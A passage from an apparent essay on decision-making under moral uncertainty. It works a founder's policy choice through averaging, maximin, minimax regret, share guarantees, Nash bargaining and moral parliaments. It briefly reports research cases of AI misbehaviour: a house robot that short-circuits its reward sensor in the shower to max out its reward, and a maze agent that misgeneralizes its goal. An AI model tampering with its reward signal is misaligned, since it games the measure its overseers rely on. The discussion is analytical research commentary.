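Agreement can also be misleading when people disagree about facts as well as values. Suppose two advisers both want to build a dam. One likes lakes and is 90% sure the dam will hold. The other wants the town washed away and is 90% sure the dam will break. If each scores the outcome he wants as 1 and the other as −1, both give the dam an expected score of 0.8. But if the founder averages their beliefs and their values separately, the dam has a 50% chance of holding and both outcomes score 0, so the expected score is 0 and there is no longer a reason to build it.

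Levi discusses a 1989 proof by Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish that no real compromise between two such people can preserve everything they agree on. He responds by pairing each person's beliefs with each person's values, which gives four evaluations. The dam scores −0.8 in two of them, so there was no real agreement to preserve. The founder avoids the problem by using the same factual beliefs for all three columns of his table, but the members of an assembly of settlers might not share the same factual beliefs.

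### Using credences as weights

If the founder uses his credences as the weights, he follows the rule that MacAskill and colleagues call *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given moral theory. On the range scale, the averages are:

| Policy | Calculation | Average | Chance of being the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
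| A | 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 63 | 60% |
| C | 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 | 61 | 0% |
| B | 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 | 45 | 30% |
| D | 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 | 10 | 10% |

Levi would object to this step. If the founder assigns probabilities to the evaluations he is torn between, he commits himself to a single weighted average and is no longer undecided. Levi also thinks that value judgements are neither true nor false, so it makes no sense to assign them probabilities.

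MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should treat uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty, even though a moral truth couldn't have been otherwise. The thousandth decimal digit of π couldn't have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

They also describe a woman who isn't sure whether chickens count as persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences matter morally. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. The argument is persuasive for someone who believes there are moral facts, but less so for a founder whose "credences" are really decisions about how much authority to give different ways of reflecting.

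If he accepts the credences and the scale, no available policy has a higher average than A. Mixtures can't have a higher average either, because a mixture's average lies between the averages of its parts. Since all three credences are positive, no policy dominates A.

This guarantees little about how the settlement will turn out. A's score of 63 is an average; its actual score will be 100, 10 or 0, and by the founder's own credences there is a 40% chance that it will be 10 or less. The guarantee also doesn't protect him from having the wrong credences. If he lowered his credence in V1 from 0.6 to 0.57 and kept the other two in the same ratio, C would have a higher average than A.

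### Whether averages matter for a single choice

An insurer can rely on averages because it sells thousands of policies, and good and bad luck roughly cancel out. The founder signs only one deed. If V3 is right, he gets 0, and no later success will make up for it. It is therefore unclear why he should care about an average he will never receive.

Even repetition wouldn't help him much, because the law of large numbers requires risks that are at least partly independent, and a mistake about values affects every valley at once. An insurer can rely on that law because a thousand houses don't all burn down together, but if V3 were right, a thousand valleys governed by policy A would all score 0.

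The usual reply is that expected utility does not depend on the long run. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for it concern single choices. The most important axiom here is *independence*, under which replacing part of a gamble with something equally good does not change the value of the whole.

Suppose the founder treats every 100 in the table as equally good and every 0 as equally bad. Suppose also that a score of 10 by V2 means that, if V2 is right, the policy is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of 0. He can then replace every score in the table with such a gamble. Signing A becomes a 63% chance of 100, and signing C becomes a 61% chance. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of 100 should choose A, even if he chooses only once.

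How well this answers the objection depends on what the scores mean. If the founder thinks that rising from 0 to 10 matters more than rising from 90 to 100, the gambles aren't equivalent to the scores they replace. He might instead average the square roots of the scores, which would give C 7.8 and A 6.9 and would also satisfy the axioms. The axioms require him to maximise the average of some utility function, but they don't establish that the scores on his table are that function. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Martin Peterson's less common set of axioms could support plain averaging, because it starts from outcomes whose values the agent has already measured.

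Someone could also reject independence. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends *risk-weighted* expected utility, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad results. The agent starts from an option's worst score and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. If the function squares the chance, A's improvement from 10 to 100, which has a 60% chance, counts for only 36% of its size. C then scores 57 and A scores 40. A's original lead is so small that even a power of 1.1 reverses it. MacAskill and colleagues are open to this approach, provided the agent treats factual risks the same way.

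The axioms also include completeness. A founder with gaps in his preferences can reply that he never accepted completeness, so the argument doesn't oblige him to treat A as better than C. But he then needs another reason to choose C, such as one of Levi's second-order values. The appeal to a single choice isn't enough by itself.

### Following the favourite value

A simpler rule, which MacAskill and colleagues call *My Favorite Theory*, is to do what the most probable value recommends. Under it, the founder would sign A, as he would by averaging, but he wouldn't need a common scale. Tarsney defends the opposing view, moral hedging, on which an agent should consider both how likely each theory is and how strong its reasons are.

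In its simplest form, the favourite-theory rule can permit a dominated policy. If two town plans are equally good under V1, the rule permits either, even if one needlessly destroys a meadow worth protecting under both V2 and V3. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman fix this by using the second most probable theory to break ties under the first, the third to break any that remain, and so on.

The rule also depends on how the agent divides up the list. Suppose the founder notices that V1 has three versions, which define comfort slightly differently, and gives each a credence of 0.2. V2 now has the highest credence, at 0.3, so under the rule he should sign B, although B scores only 20 by every version of V1. Gustafsson and Torpman would count two versions as one theory if the agent is certain that it will never face a choice on which their recommendations differ.

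MacAskill and colleagues reply that most people can't be certain of this, so they may have only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. Someone with a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism would have to follow utilitarianism, even if all 98 versions opposed it. This reply applies less to the founder than to most people. If the deed is the only choice he will ever make under these values, and all three versions of V1 recommend A, the versions count as one theory and he signs A again.

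A related rule, *My Favorite Option*, avoids the problem by choosing whichever option is most likely to be right. This guarantees the founder a 60% chance of having signed the best available policy, and no other choice gives him a higher chance. If he signs C instead, he knows that whichever value is right, some other policy would have been better.

MacAskill and colleagues think that an agent can be right to choose an option it knows isn't the best. In their example, Susan must choose a medicine without knowing whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters, and she finds both views equally likely. Two of her three options are each right by one view and extremely wrong by the other. They argue that she should choose the third, which is slightly wrong by both.

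Neither favourite rule can recommend such a compromise, however evenly the agent's credences are divided. With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the founder would still sign A under both rules, even though A would average 43 and C would average 57.

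## Worst-case guarantees and why they stop at one half

Policy A has the highest average only if the founder's credences are about right. A worst-case floor doesn't use credences at all.

### Maximin and minimax regret

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed *maximin*, the rule of choosing the policy whose lowest score is highest. The founder would choose C under this rule, because it scores at least 40 by every value. B can score as low as 20, and A and D as low as 0.

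*Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage suggested in 1951, chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) describes the largest regret as the loss if an adversary could pick the person's utility function. If the founder chose C, the adversary would pick V3, for a regret of 60. B's largest regret is 80, and A's and D's are 100, so this rule also selects C.

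On the range scale, the rules always agree. The best policy by each value scores 100, so regret is 100 minus the score, and a policy's largest regret comes from its lowest score. Allowing mixtures doesn't change this, because by any given value a mixture never scores higher than the best policy in it.

The rules can disagree on raw scores. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives a small example. Its columns are states of the world, but they could equally be two candidate values.

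| Option | First column | Second column | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Maximin ranks the second option higher because its lowest score is 1 point higher. Minimax regret ranks the first option higher because it falls only 1 point short of the best score in the first column, while the second option falls 10 points short in the second column. On the range scale, each option scores 0 in one column and 100 in the other, so both rules rank them equally.

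The choice of scale matters most when every policy looks bad by one value. Suppose the founder added a value by which every policy scores between −1,000 and −999. Under maximin on raw scores, this value alone would determine the choice of policy. Under minimax regret on raw scores, it would hardly matter, because the policies differ by at most 1 point. The range scale would stretch that 1-point range to 100 points and give the value as much influence as any other. The right treatment depends on whether a point means the same thing by each value, which the founder usually doesn't know.

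Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, met a similar problem when training agents in mazes. An adversary rewarded for minimising an agent's score has an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals, from which the agent learns nothing. Rewarding the adversary for maximising regret removes that incentive, because no agent could have done better in those mazes. They prove that minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap in score between success and failure is larger than the variation among successes or among failures.

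Minimax regret also has a disadvantage, which Puppe and Schlag describe using axioms based on those of the mathematician John Milnor. Adding an option can change how it ranks the existing ones, which never happens with maximin on raw scores. If a third option scores 15 and 0 in the example above, the first option's largest regret rises to 15 and the second's to 14, so the second now ranks higher. The third option itself ranks last, with a largest regret of 20. Maximin has the same fault on the range scale, because that scale also depends on which options are available.

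### The founder's highest floor

The founder can raise his floor from 40 to 50 by using a mixture. If he combines 75% C, 5% A and 20% D, the scores are:

- **V1:** 0.75 × 60 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 = 50
- **V2:** 0.75 × 70 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 = 53
- **V3:** 0.75 × 40 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.20 × 100 = 50

No mixture can guarantee more than 50. The V1 and V3 scores add up to 100 for A, C and D, and to 50 for B. A mixture's total is an average of these totals, so it can't exceed 100, and its two scores can't both be above 50.

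This mixture averages 50.9 when weighted by the founder's credences, about 12 points less than A. He can avoid part of that loss with a mixture of five sixths C and one sixth D, which scores 50, 58⅓ and 50 and averages 52.5. The second mixture dominates the first, but maximin doesn't distinguish between them because both have a lowest score of 50. A founder who uses maximin should therefore check whether another policy with the same lowest score is better by some value.

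If the founder carries out the mixture by lottery, he has a one in six chance of drawing D, which scores 0 by both V1 and V2. The adversary knows the proportions but must pick a value before the draw. If the founder can't divide the land and wants a score that the settlement will certainly reach, the best he can do is C's 40.

A floor of 50 means only that the result is at least halfway between the worst and best available policies by each value. Halfway may be very good if even the worst policy under V1 houses everyone decently, or terrible if even the best one leaves most people hungry.

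### Finding the policy when the list is long

With three values and four policies, the founder can find the highest floor by hand. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) solves a much larger version, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward for each action it takes in each state. The agent knows only that the reward function lies in some set, for example one defined by upper and lower limits on each reward. The set usually contains infinitely many functions, so the agent can't check them one by one.

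Their method treats the problem as a game and gradually expands the adversary's choices:

1. Find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against a short list of reward functions.
2. Search the whole set for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the figure from the first step, stop. Otherwise, add the function to the list and start again.

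The founder could do the same with his table. If the list contains only V1, he chooses A, which has no regret under V1. The adversary then picks V3, under which A has a regret of 100. With V1 and V3 on the list, the founder might choose a mixture of half A and half D, which has a regret of 50 under each. The adversary then picks V2, under which this mixture scores only 5. With all three values on the list, the founder finds the mixture of five sixths C and one sixth D. The adversary can't cause a regret above 50 for this mixture, so the founder stops.

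The first step gives a lower bound on the smallest achievable worst-case regret, because a short list restricts the adversary. The second step gives an upper bound, because it computes the actual worst-case regret of a particular policy. The agent can therefore stop early and still know how far it might be from the best guarantee.

The second step is slow. An agent using maximin can work backwards one stage at a time, but doing this with minimax regret would let the adversary switch reward functions between stages, as if V1 were right in spring and V3 in autumn. Regan and Boutilier instead make the adversary keep to one function throughout. They could compute the exact solution only for small problems. With a faster approximation, the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%.

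They then used the method to decide what to ask a user. Each question was whether a particular reward was at least some amount, and the program chose rewards that were both uncertain and important to its current policy or to the adversary's reply. In 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards, it reduced the worst-case regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which means the policy it found was certainly optimal. The remaining ranges of possible rewards still added up to 67.8% of their original width, and little was known about most of the rewards.

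A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. When the program chose its policy by maximin, its questions covered just over 68% and it found worse policies.

A founder with a few days left could use his time in the same way. A small change in the V2 scores wouldn't alter his floor, because his best mixture scores 58⅓ by V2, well above 50. The conflict between V1 and V3 limits his floor. If he could raise C's V3 score to 60 without lowering its V1 score, C alone would guarantee 60.

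### Why the limit is one half

The founder's limit of 50 follows from his particular scores, but two theorems show that the same limit of one half applies much more widely. The first concerns an agent whose evidence about value may be wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The robot sees only the readings, but its success and regret depend on the true reward, which is between 0 and 1 at each step.

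They prove that if any true reward could lie behind any reading, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy there is. The proof compares two worlds:

1. Take any possible world and construct its mirror image. Wherever the true reward is r, make it 1 − r, and change the sensor's faults so that all the readings stay the same. Since the agent has ruled nothing out, the mirror world is also possible.
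2. The agent sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves in the same way. If it collects a total of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
3. Let M be the highest total that any policy could collect in the first world and m the lowest. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m.
4. The agent's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.
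5. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the first world. Starting with the world in which this gap is largest gives the theorem.

For example, suppose that over 10 steps the best policy collects 9, the worst collects 1 and the agent collects 6. Its regret is 3. In the mirror world it collects 4 when it could have collected 9, so its regret is 5. The two regrets add up to 8 whatever the agent does, so no behaviour could have kept both below 4.

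Collecting more readings doesn't help, because the proof also covers agents that learn. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, it can't rule out that the reading for cakes is the faulty one and the shower is good. The founder's feeling that comfort matters is also a reading, and if it could be wrong in any way, it gives him no more reason to build a comfortable town than to avoid building one.

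Turner's theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* involves no readings and assumes that the agent can't find out which value is right. It also assumes that the agent's list contains both a value and its reverse. Reversing a value means multiplying all its scores by a negative number and optionally adding a constant. Unless the value scores all policies equally, every policy then has a proportional regret of at least one half under at least one of the two values.

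Proportional regret doesn't change when someone alters the units or the zero point, so we can treat the reverse as the original value with a minus sign in front of every score. The minus sign makes the best policy the worst and the worst policy the best. A policy that had lost a fraction p of the distance between them has now lost 1 − p:

proportional regret by the reverse = 1 − proportional regret by the original

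At least one of p and 1 − p is one half or more, which completes the proof. On the range scale, a policy that scores 70 under a value scores 30 under the reverse of that value.

Turner also shows that an agent with almost no information automatically meets the condition. If the agent has a real choice to make and knows only that the reward in each state lies between two limits, its list must contain some value that matters to the choice, along with that value's reverse.

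V3 scores three of the four policies exactly as the reverse of V1 would, but it gives B 30 instead of 80. Since V3 never scores a policy higher than the reverse would, the founder still can't guarantee more than 50.

An agent can sometimes reach one half. In Turner's illustration, one value rewards only being in one state, another rewards only being in a second state, and the agent alternates between them. But the theorem sets only an upper limit on guarantees, and an agent can't always reach it. If there are three values and three policies, and each policy scores 100 by a different value and 0 by the other two, no mixture of the policies can guarantee more than 33⅓.

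### Ruling values out

Both proofs require that the reverse of some value also be possible, so an agent can do better only if it has grounds for excluding some possibilities. Everitt and colleagues assume that the sensor is known to work in some states, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory, and that it is faulty in at most a certain number of others. All their positive results depend on this assumption. They considered assuming instead that every reading is nearly right, but that would exclude the cases that worried them, such as a sensor that shows the maximum when the true reward is zero.

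Ruling out some cases doesn't always solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues show that agents that weigh possible faults by their probability can still have nearly the largest possible regret, even when the faults are limited and the environment is otherwise easy. They found it more promising to give the agent better evidence, such as stories about how people behave. An agent whose sensor breaks in the shower could then judge the shower without relying on that sensor.

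If the founder could rule out V3, his floor would rise from 50 to 64. A mixture of 10% A and 90% C scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 by V1 and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 70 = 64 by V2. No mixture can guarantee more. With a weight of 0.6 on V1 and 0.4 on V2, A and C both average 64, B averages 52 and D averages 0. No mixture can therefore average more than 64, so none can score above 64 by both values.

He needs a reason to exclude a value, since shortening the list doesn't change which value is right. He can probably exclude the reverse of V1, under which misery is good, because he can't imagine reaching it through any way of reflecting that he would respect. This relies on an assumption about what counts as good reflection, which most people share. The same reason doesn't apply to V3, to which he gives a credence of 0.1. If he excludes V3 and it turns out to be right, his mixture scores only 36.

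An agent can avoid the limit in another way if it will later see which case it is in. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of the training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner can come within 1% of the best average score. It may fail completely in new mazes where the cheese is never in the corner.

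Minimax regret prevents this, at least in theory. If the mouse ignores the cheese, an adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner. A policy whose worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum is provably also within that margin of the best average score, however often each maze comes up. The margin can be small because the mouse sees the maze it is in, so a single policy can be best in every maze and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. In experiments, methods that approximate minimax regret avoided the wrong goal more often than standard training did, though they sometimes failed too.

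This works for the founder's uncertainty about facts, such as whether the east bank floods. But the theorem also assumes that training rewards the mouse correctly for reaching the cheese in the unusual mazes. Nothing in the valley after the signing will show which candidate value is right, so no instruction can depend on the answer, though later correction could still help.

### When unlikely values control the decision

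The founder's floor doesn't depend on his credence in V3. If that credence fell from one in ten to one in a million, he would still give D a one in six chance under maximin. The other two credences would then be about two thirds and one third, and the mixture would average 17 points less than A instead of 10.5.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, makes this objection with a choice between two jobs. You live in New York and can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago at once, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death, so under maximin you must stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi concludes that the rule leads to absurd decisions and that people should maximise expected utility instead.

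Absurd results are even easier to produce with values, because anyone can invent a value. Suppose someone tells the founder that perhaps only flooding the valley has any worth. He adds this view as V4 and adds flooding as a fifth policy, which scores 100 by V4 and 0 by the other values. Even though his credence in V4 is practically zero, maximin now has him flood the valley with probability one third and use his earlier mixture with probability two thirds, for a floor of 33⅓.

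Averaging has its own version of this problem, called swamping, which *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) discusses as fanaticism. The range scale prevents swamping for averages but gives no such protection to a founder who uses maximin.

The usual reply is that credences can decide which values go on the list, even if the rule ignores them afterwards. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, a program for dividing charitable funds between projects, begins by asking users which worldviews they give a non-trivial credence. A minimum of one in a thousand would remove V4. Higher minimums give the founder higher floors, but these protect fewer values:

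| Values on the list | Combined credence | Best floor by those values | Policy | Average over all three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, V2 and V3 | 100% | 50 | ⅚ C, ⅙ D | 52.5 |
| V1 and V2 | 90% | 64 | 10% A, 90% C | 61.2 |
| V1 | 60% | 100 | A | 63 |

In the second row, the founder's credences give a 90% chance that the right value is one that gives his mixture 64. This assurance is reasonable to want, but it is no longer a worst-case guarantee. Regan and Boutilier object to a similar method, which evaluates a policy by what it achieves with a given probability, because it doesn't limit how bad the remaining cases can be.

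The cut-off also makes the founder's floor sensitive to small changes in credence. If he sets it at 10%, raising his credence in V3 from 9.9% to 10.1% lowers his floor from 64 to 50 and brings D into the mixture. This is a good reason to keep the cut-off low, so that it removes only values he would be embarrassed to defend. But a low cut-off leaves V3 on the list, which limits his floor to 50.

### Choosing between a floor and an average

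How far the founder should rely on an average depends partly on how wrong his credences might be. If he keeps his credences in V2 and V3 in a ratio of three to one, A has a higher average than the mixture of C and D as long as his credence in V1 is above about 0.49. A founder who is sure his credence should be above that threshold gives up expected value by insisting on the guaranteed floor. A founder who thinks his credence could just as well have been 0.4, had he read different books, has more reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on it.

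To choose a floor, he still has to compare scores across columns. If he doesn't know whether 40 by V3 is better or worse than 60 by V1, he doesn't know which of C's scores is lowest.

Peres (2021) defends maximin on practical grounds, in discussing how societies should choose principles of justice. The philosopher John Rawls favoured protecting the worst-off position, while Harsanyi favoured maximising the average outcome for someone equally likely to occupy any position. Peres argues that maximin is simple to compute, which helps people agree on an answer, and that social norms require people to be prudent when they decide for others. Simplicity would help an assembly whose members disagree about the credences, because they could all check that C never scores below 40.

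The second point seems to apply to the founder, who is deciding for people not yet born. But he uses maximin to protect candidate values, and protecting people's interests may require a different approach. The settlers need homes, and the mixture that protects V3 gives them a one in six chance of having none. Caution on their behalf could be a reason to choose C over A, since C does reasonably well on V1 and V2, but it gives little reason to add D.

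The founder doesn't have to choose one extreme or the other. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, propose deciding how far the worst case may fall short of the best guarantee, then choosing the highest average within that limit. The probabilities for the average can be guesses based on experience, since the limit still holds if they are wrong. For the founder, this gives:

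| Required floor | Best policy | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 63 |
| 20 | ½ A, ½ C | 62 |
| 40 | C | 61 |
| 45 | 11/12 C, 1/12 D | 56.75 |
| 50 | ⅚ C, ⅙ D | 52.5 |

The first 40 points of guarantee lower the average by only 2, but the last 10 lower it by another 8.5. This is because the founder can raise the V3 score further only by including D, which is worthless by the two values he finds most likely. He should stop at C, which also doesn't need a lottery, unless he has a particular reason to want the last 10 points.

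## Dividing the future among the candidate values

A *share guarantee* protects each value in proportion to its credence, whereas a worst-case floor does not depend on how likely each value is. Given the founder's credences, a policy meets this guarantee if it scores at least 60 under V1, 30 under V2 and 10 under V3.

### Lottery or division

The founder could give V3 its tenth by drawing lots, with a one in ten chance of signing D, or by leaving a tenth of the land untouched. The lottery gives V3 a share of the chances, while dividing the land secures it a share of the results only if value grows in proportion to land.

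| How V3's score depends on the area left wild | Score from a tenth of the land | Average score from a one in ten chance of all of it |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the area | 10 | 10 |
| With the square root of the area | 32 | 10 |
| With the square of the area | 1 | 10 |
| Only a wholly wild valley counts | 0 | 10 |

Dividing the land is better when the first acres matter most, as they might for a rare orchid that grows in one meadow. If the last acres matter most, a lottery is better on average, though D loses it nine times out of ten. The founder could also treat his values differently, but the calculations below assume that value is proportional to land, so they apply to both methods.

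### Dividing by credence

Suppose he gives 60% of the valley to A, 30% to B and 10% to D. The scores are:

- **V1:** 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 66
- **V2:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 36
- **V3:** 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 19

Under these assumptions, every value gets at least its share, because its own part of the valley scores 100 and the rest can't score below 0.

Many people find this kind of division natural when they give to charity. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine Jane, who is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split her fortune according to her credences, and they note that some large philanthropists seem to distribute billions of dollars roughly this way.

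Maximising the average rarely leads to a split. Say Jane has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup, and a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the two theories share a unit, every dollar she moves from soup to deworming raises the average, so she maximises it by giving everything to deworming.

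The founder's division averages 52.3, almost 11 points less than A. It is also wasteful, because a mixture of 20% A and 80% C scores higher under all three of the values the division protects (68, 58 and 32). The division leaves out C because C ranks first under none of the values, although it ranks second under all three.

The waste can be total when two values have opposite aims. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, Jane is torn between two theories, one implying that she should fund a fertility programme and the other that she should fund contraception. If she splits her money, the births and the prevented births cancel out, and the result is worth 0 on both theories. Funding bed nets against malaria would be worth 3 on both. Two people with these views would have reason to fund bed nets together, an arrangement that Toby Ord calls *moral trade*. The founder can look for such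 trades among his own candidate values.

### Bargaining among the values

Any mixture of A and C with between 15% and 52% A is better than the division by all three values. Mixtures with more A are better under V1, and those with more C are better under V2 and V3, so the founder needs a way to choose among them.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the values as parties to a negotiation and apply a solution based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. The *disagreement point* is the set of scores that the parties would end up with if they failed to agree. Each party's gain is its score minus its score at that point. The solution is the available mixture with the highest *Nash product*, in which the credences are exponents:

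Nash product = (gain by V1)^0.6 × (gain by V2)^0.3 × (gain by V3)^0.1

If failing to agree would score 0 by every value, the solution is about 7% A and 93% C, which scores roughly 63, 66 and 37. Its average is about 61, only 2 points below A's.

This solution always satisfies the share guarantee when the disagreement point is 0 and mixtures are available:

1. Call the solution's scores s1, s2 and s3, and take any other policy, with scores t1, t2 and t3. Move a tiny fraction of the mixture over to that policy.
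2. The Nash product rises if 0.6 × t1/s1 + 0.3 × t2/s2 + 0.1 × t3/s3 is more than 1. It is already as high as possible, so this sum is at most 1.
3. Now let the other policy be the best one by V1, so that t1 is 100. None of the three terms is negative, so the first can't exceed 1 by itself. Therefore 0.6 × 100/s1 is at most 1, and s1 is at least 60.

The same steps show that s2 is at least 30 and s3 at least 10.

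Unlike an average, the Nash product needs no common scale. Multiplying every V3 score by ten changes all the products by the same factor, so the solution doesn't change. The founder therefore doesn't need to know whether V3's stakes are really ten times as large as the others', which could move the highest average from A to D. The founder can also split V1 into three versions with credences of 0.2 each without changing the solution, provided they score the policies alike, because the exponents still add up to 0.6.

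The solution also changes gradually with the credences. When V1's credence drops from 0.6 to 0.57, C's average rises above A's, but the bargain only loses its 7% of A.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising the Nash product is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of the gains, so a loss counts for more when it falls on a value that has gained little. This favours compromise, but they doubt that it does so for the right reason. Someone who splits a charity budget between poverty and animal welfare would probably prefer the split to tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner. But if value is proportional to money, the Nash product is the same either way. A founder who chose this method because he disliked gambling with the valley would need another reason to divide the land instead of drawing lots.

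### Where the bargain starts

The founder has to choose the disagreement point, because candidate values don't negotiate and there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The result depends heavily on this choice.

| If there is no agreement | Scores at that point | Bargain | Scores of the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value gets its worst score | 0, 0, 0 | 7% A, 93% C | 63, 66, 37 |
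| The same, but D isn't feasible | 20, 10, 0 | 20% A, 80% C | 68, 58, 32 |
| He divides the land by credence | 66, 36, 19 | 39% A, 61% C | 76, 47, 24 |
| Nobody builds anything | 0, 0, 100 | D | 0, 0, 100 |

The first two rows show that the menu still affects the bargain. When the surveyor reports that D was never feasible, the worst available score rises under both V1 and V2. This improves V1's bargaining position and nearly triples A's share of the mixture, even though D had no share in the original bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking each value's worst score among the undominated policies only. This stops a policy that nobody would choose from affecting the result, but it doesn't help here because D is undominated.

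In the last row, V3 has a veto. A wholly untouched valley is already the best outcome by V3, so the only possible bargain is D, and V1 and V2 get nothing. Starting from "doing nothing" gives the founder's least likely value complete control, so it is not a neutral starting point.

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the division by credence, as in the third row, and imagine that each theory owns its share of the resources and trades only if it gains. This secures the share guarantee, since no theory has to accept less than it could get from its own share. Keeping the exponents would count the credences twice, because they already set the shares, and this would favour V1. Kaczmarek and colleagues' own formula has no exponents. For the founder it gives about 28% A and 72% C, with scores of roughly 71, 53 and 29.

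An unlikely value can sometimes determine the whole bargain. Suppose the founder could choose only between A and D, with credences of 0.9 in V1 and 0.1 in V3. If failing to agree scored 0 by both, the bargain would be 90% A and 10% D, in proportion to the credences. But if it scored −1,000 by V1 and 0 by V3, the bargain would be to sign D outright, because almost any agreement would be a large gain by V1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is less prone to fanaticism than averaging but isn't immune to it.

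The founder can avoid such results by starting from the division by credence, but he then has to justify that starting point. It seems fair for credences to determine the share each value is entitled to if they represent how much authority he gives to different ways of reflecting. If they are probabilities of being right, it is less obvious why a value that is probably wrong should be entitled to any share.

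### A parliament of values

Nick Bostrom proposed a less mathematical version in 2006 and developed it with Ord. The agent imagines a *moral parliament* to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the agent does what they decide.

Under ordinary majority voting, V1's 60 delegates out of 100 would pass A however the others voted. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) therefore recommend *proportional-chances voting*, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Even a small party can then bargain, because the others want to keep its favourite option out of the lottery.

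If each of the founder's delegates voted for their favourite policy, the expected scores would be 66, 36 and 19. If they instead agreed that 20 of V1's delegates would vote for A and everyone else for C, the expected scores would rise to 68, 58 and 32.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the effect with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her favourite theory, in which she has 40% credence, counts only human welfare and favours the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. The curry has only a 30% chance of being permissible, but no delegate strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose it.

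A lottery might still select something that almost every delegate opposes. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord let the delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will decide, then adopt the option with the most votes. Members of a real parliament would soon notice, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they never find out.

This trick weakens the guarantee. Under the deal above, C has 80 votes and wins, so V1 scores 60. V1's delegates had agreed to the deal for an expected 68 and could have had 66 by refusing. If the delegates failed to reach a deal, A would win with 60 votes and V3 would get nothing. A founder who wants the share guarantee has to accept a real lottery or division.

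Both the parliament and the Nash solution can give different answers depending on how much the agent decides at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a million dollars on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping homeless people. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, which gives far more weight to the choice about money, and a common-sense theory, which gives far more weight to the choice about killing. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, which scores 9 by both theories on a scale from −10 to 10, compared with an average of 0 for the coin tosses.

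Newberry and Ord see the same dilemma for parliaments. Narrow decisions miss trades that every party would welcome, while a single decision about a whole life is too complicated to work out. Averaging avoids this problem if the choices are independent and the scale is fixed. This is one reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of averaging to their own proposal.

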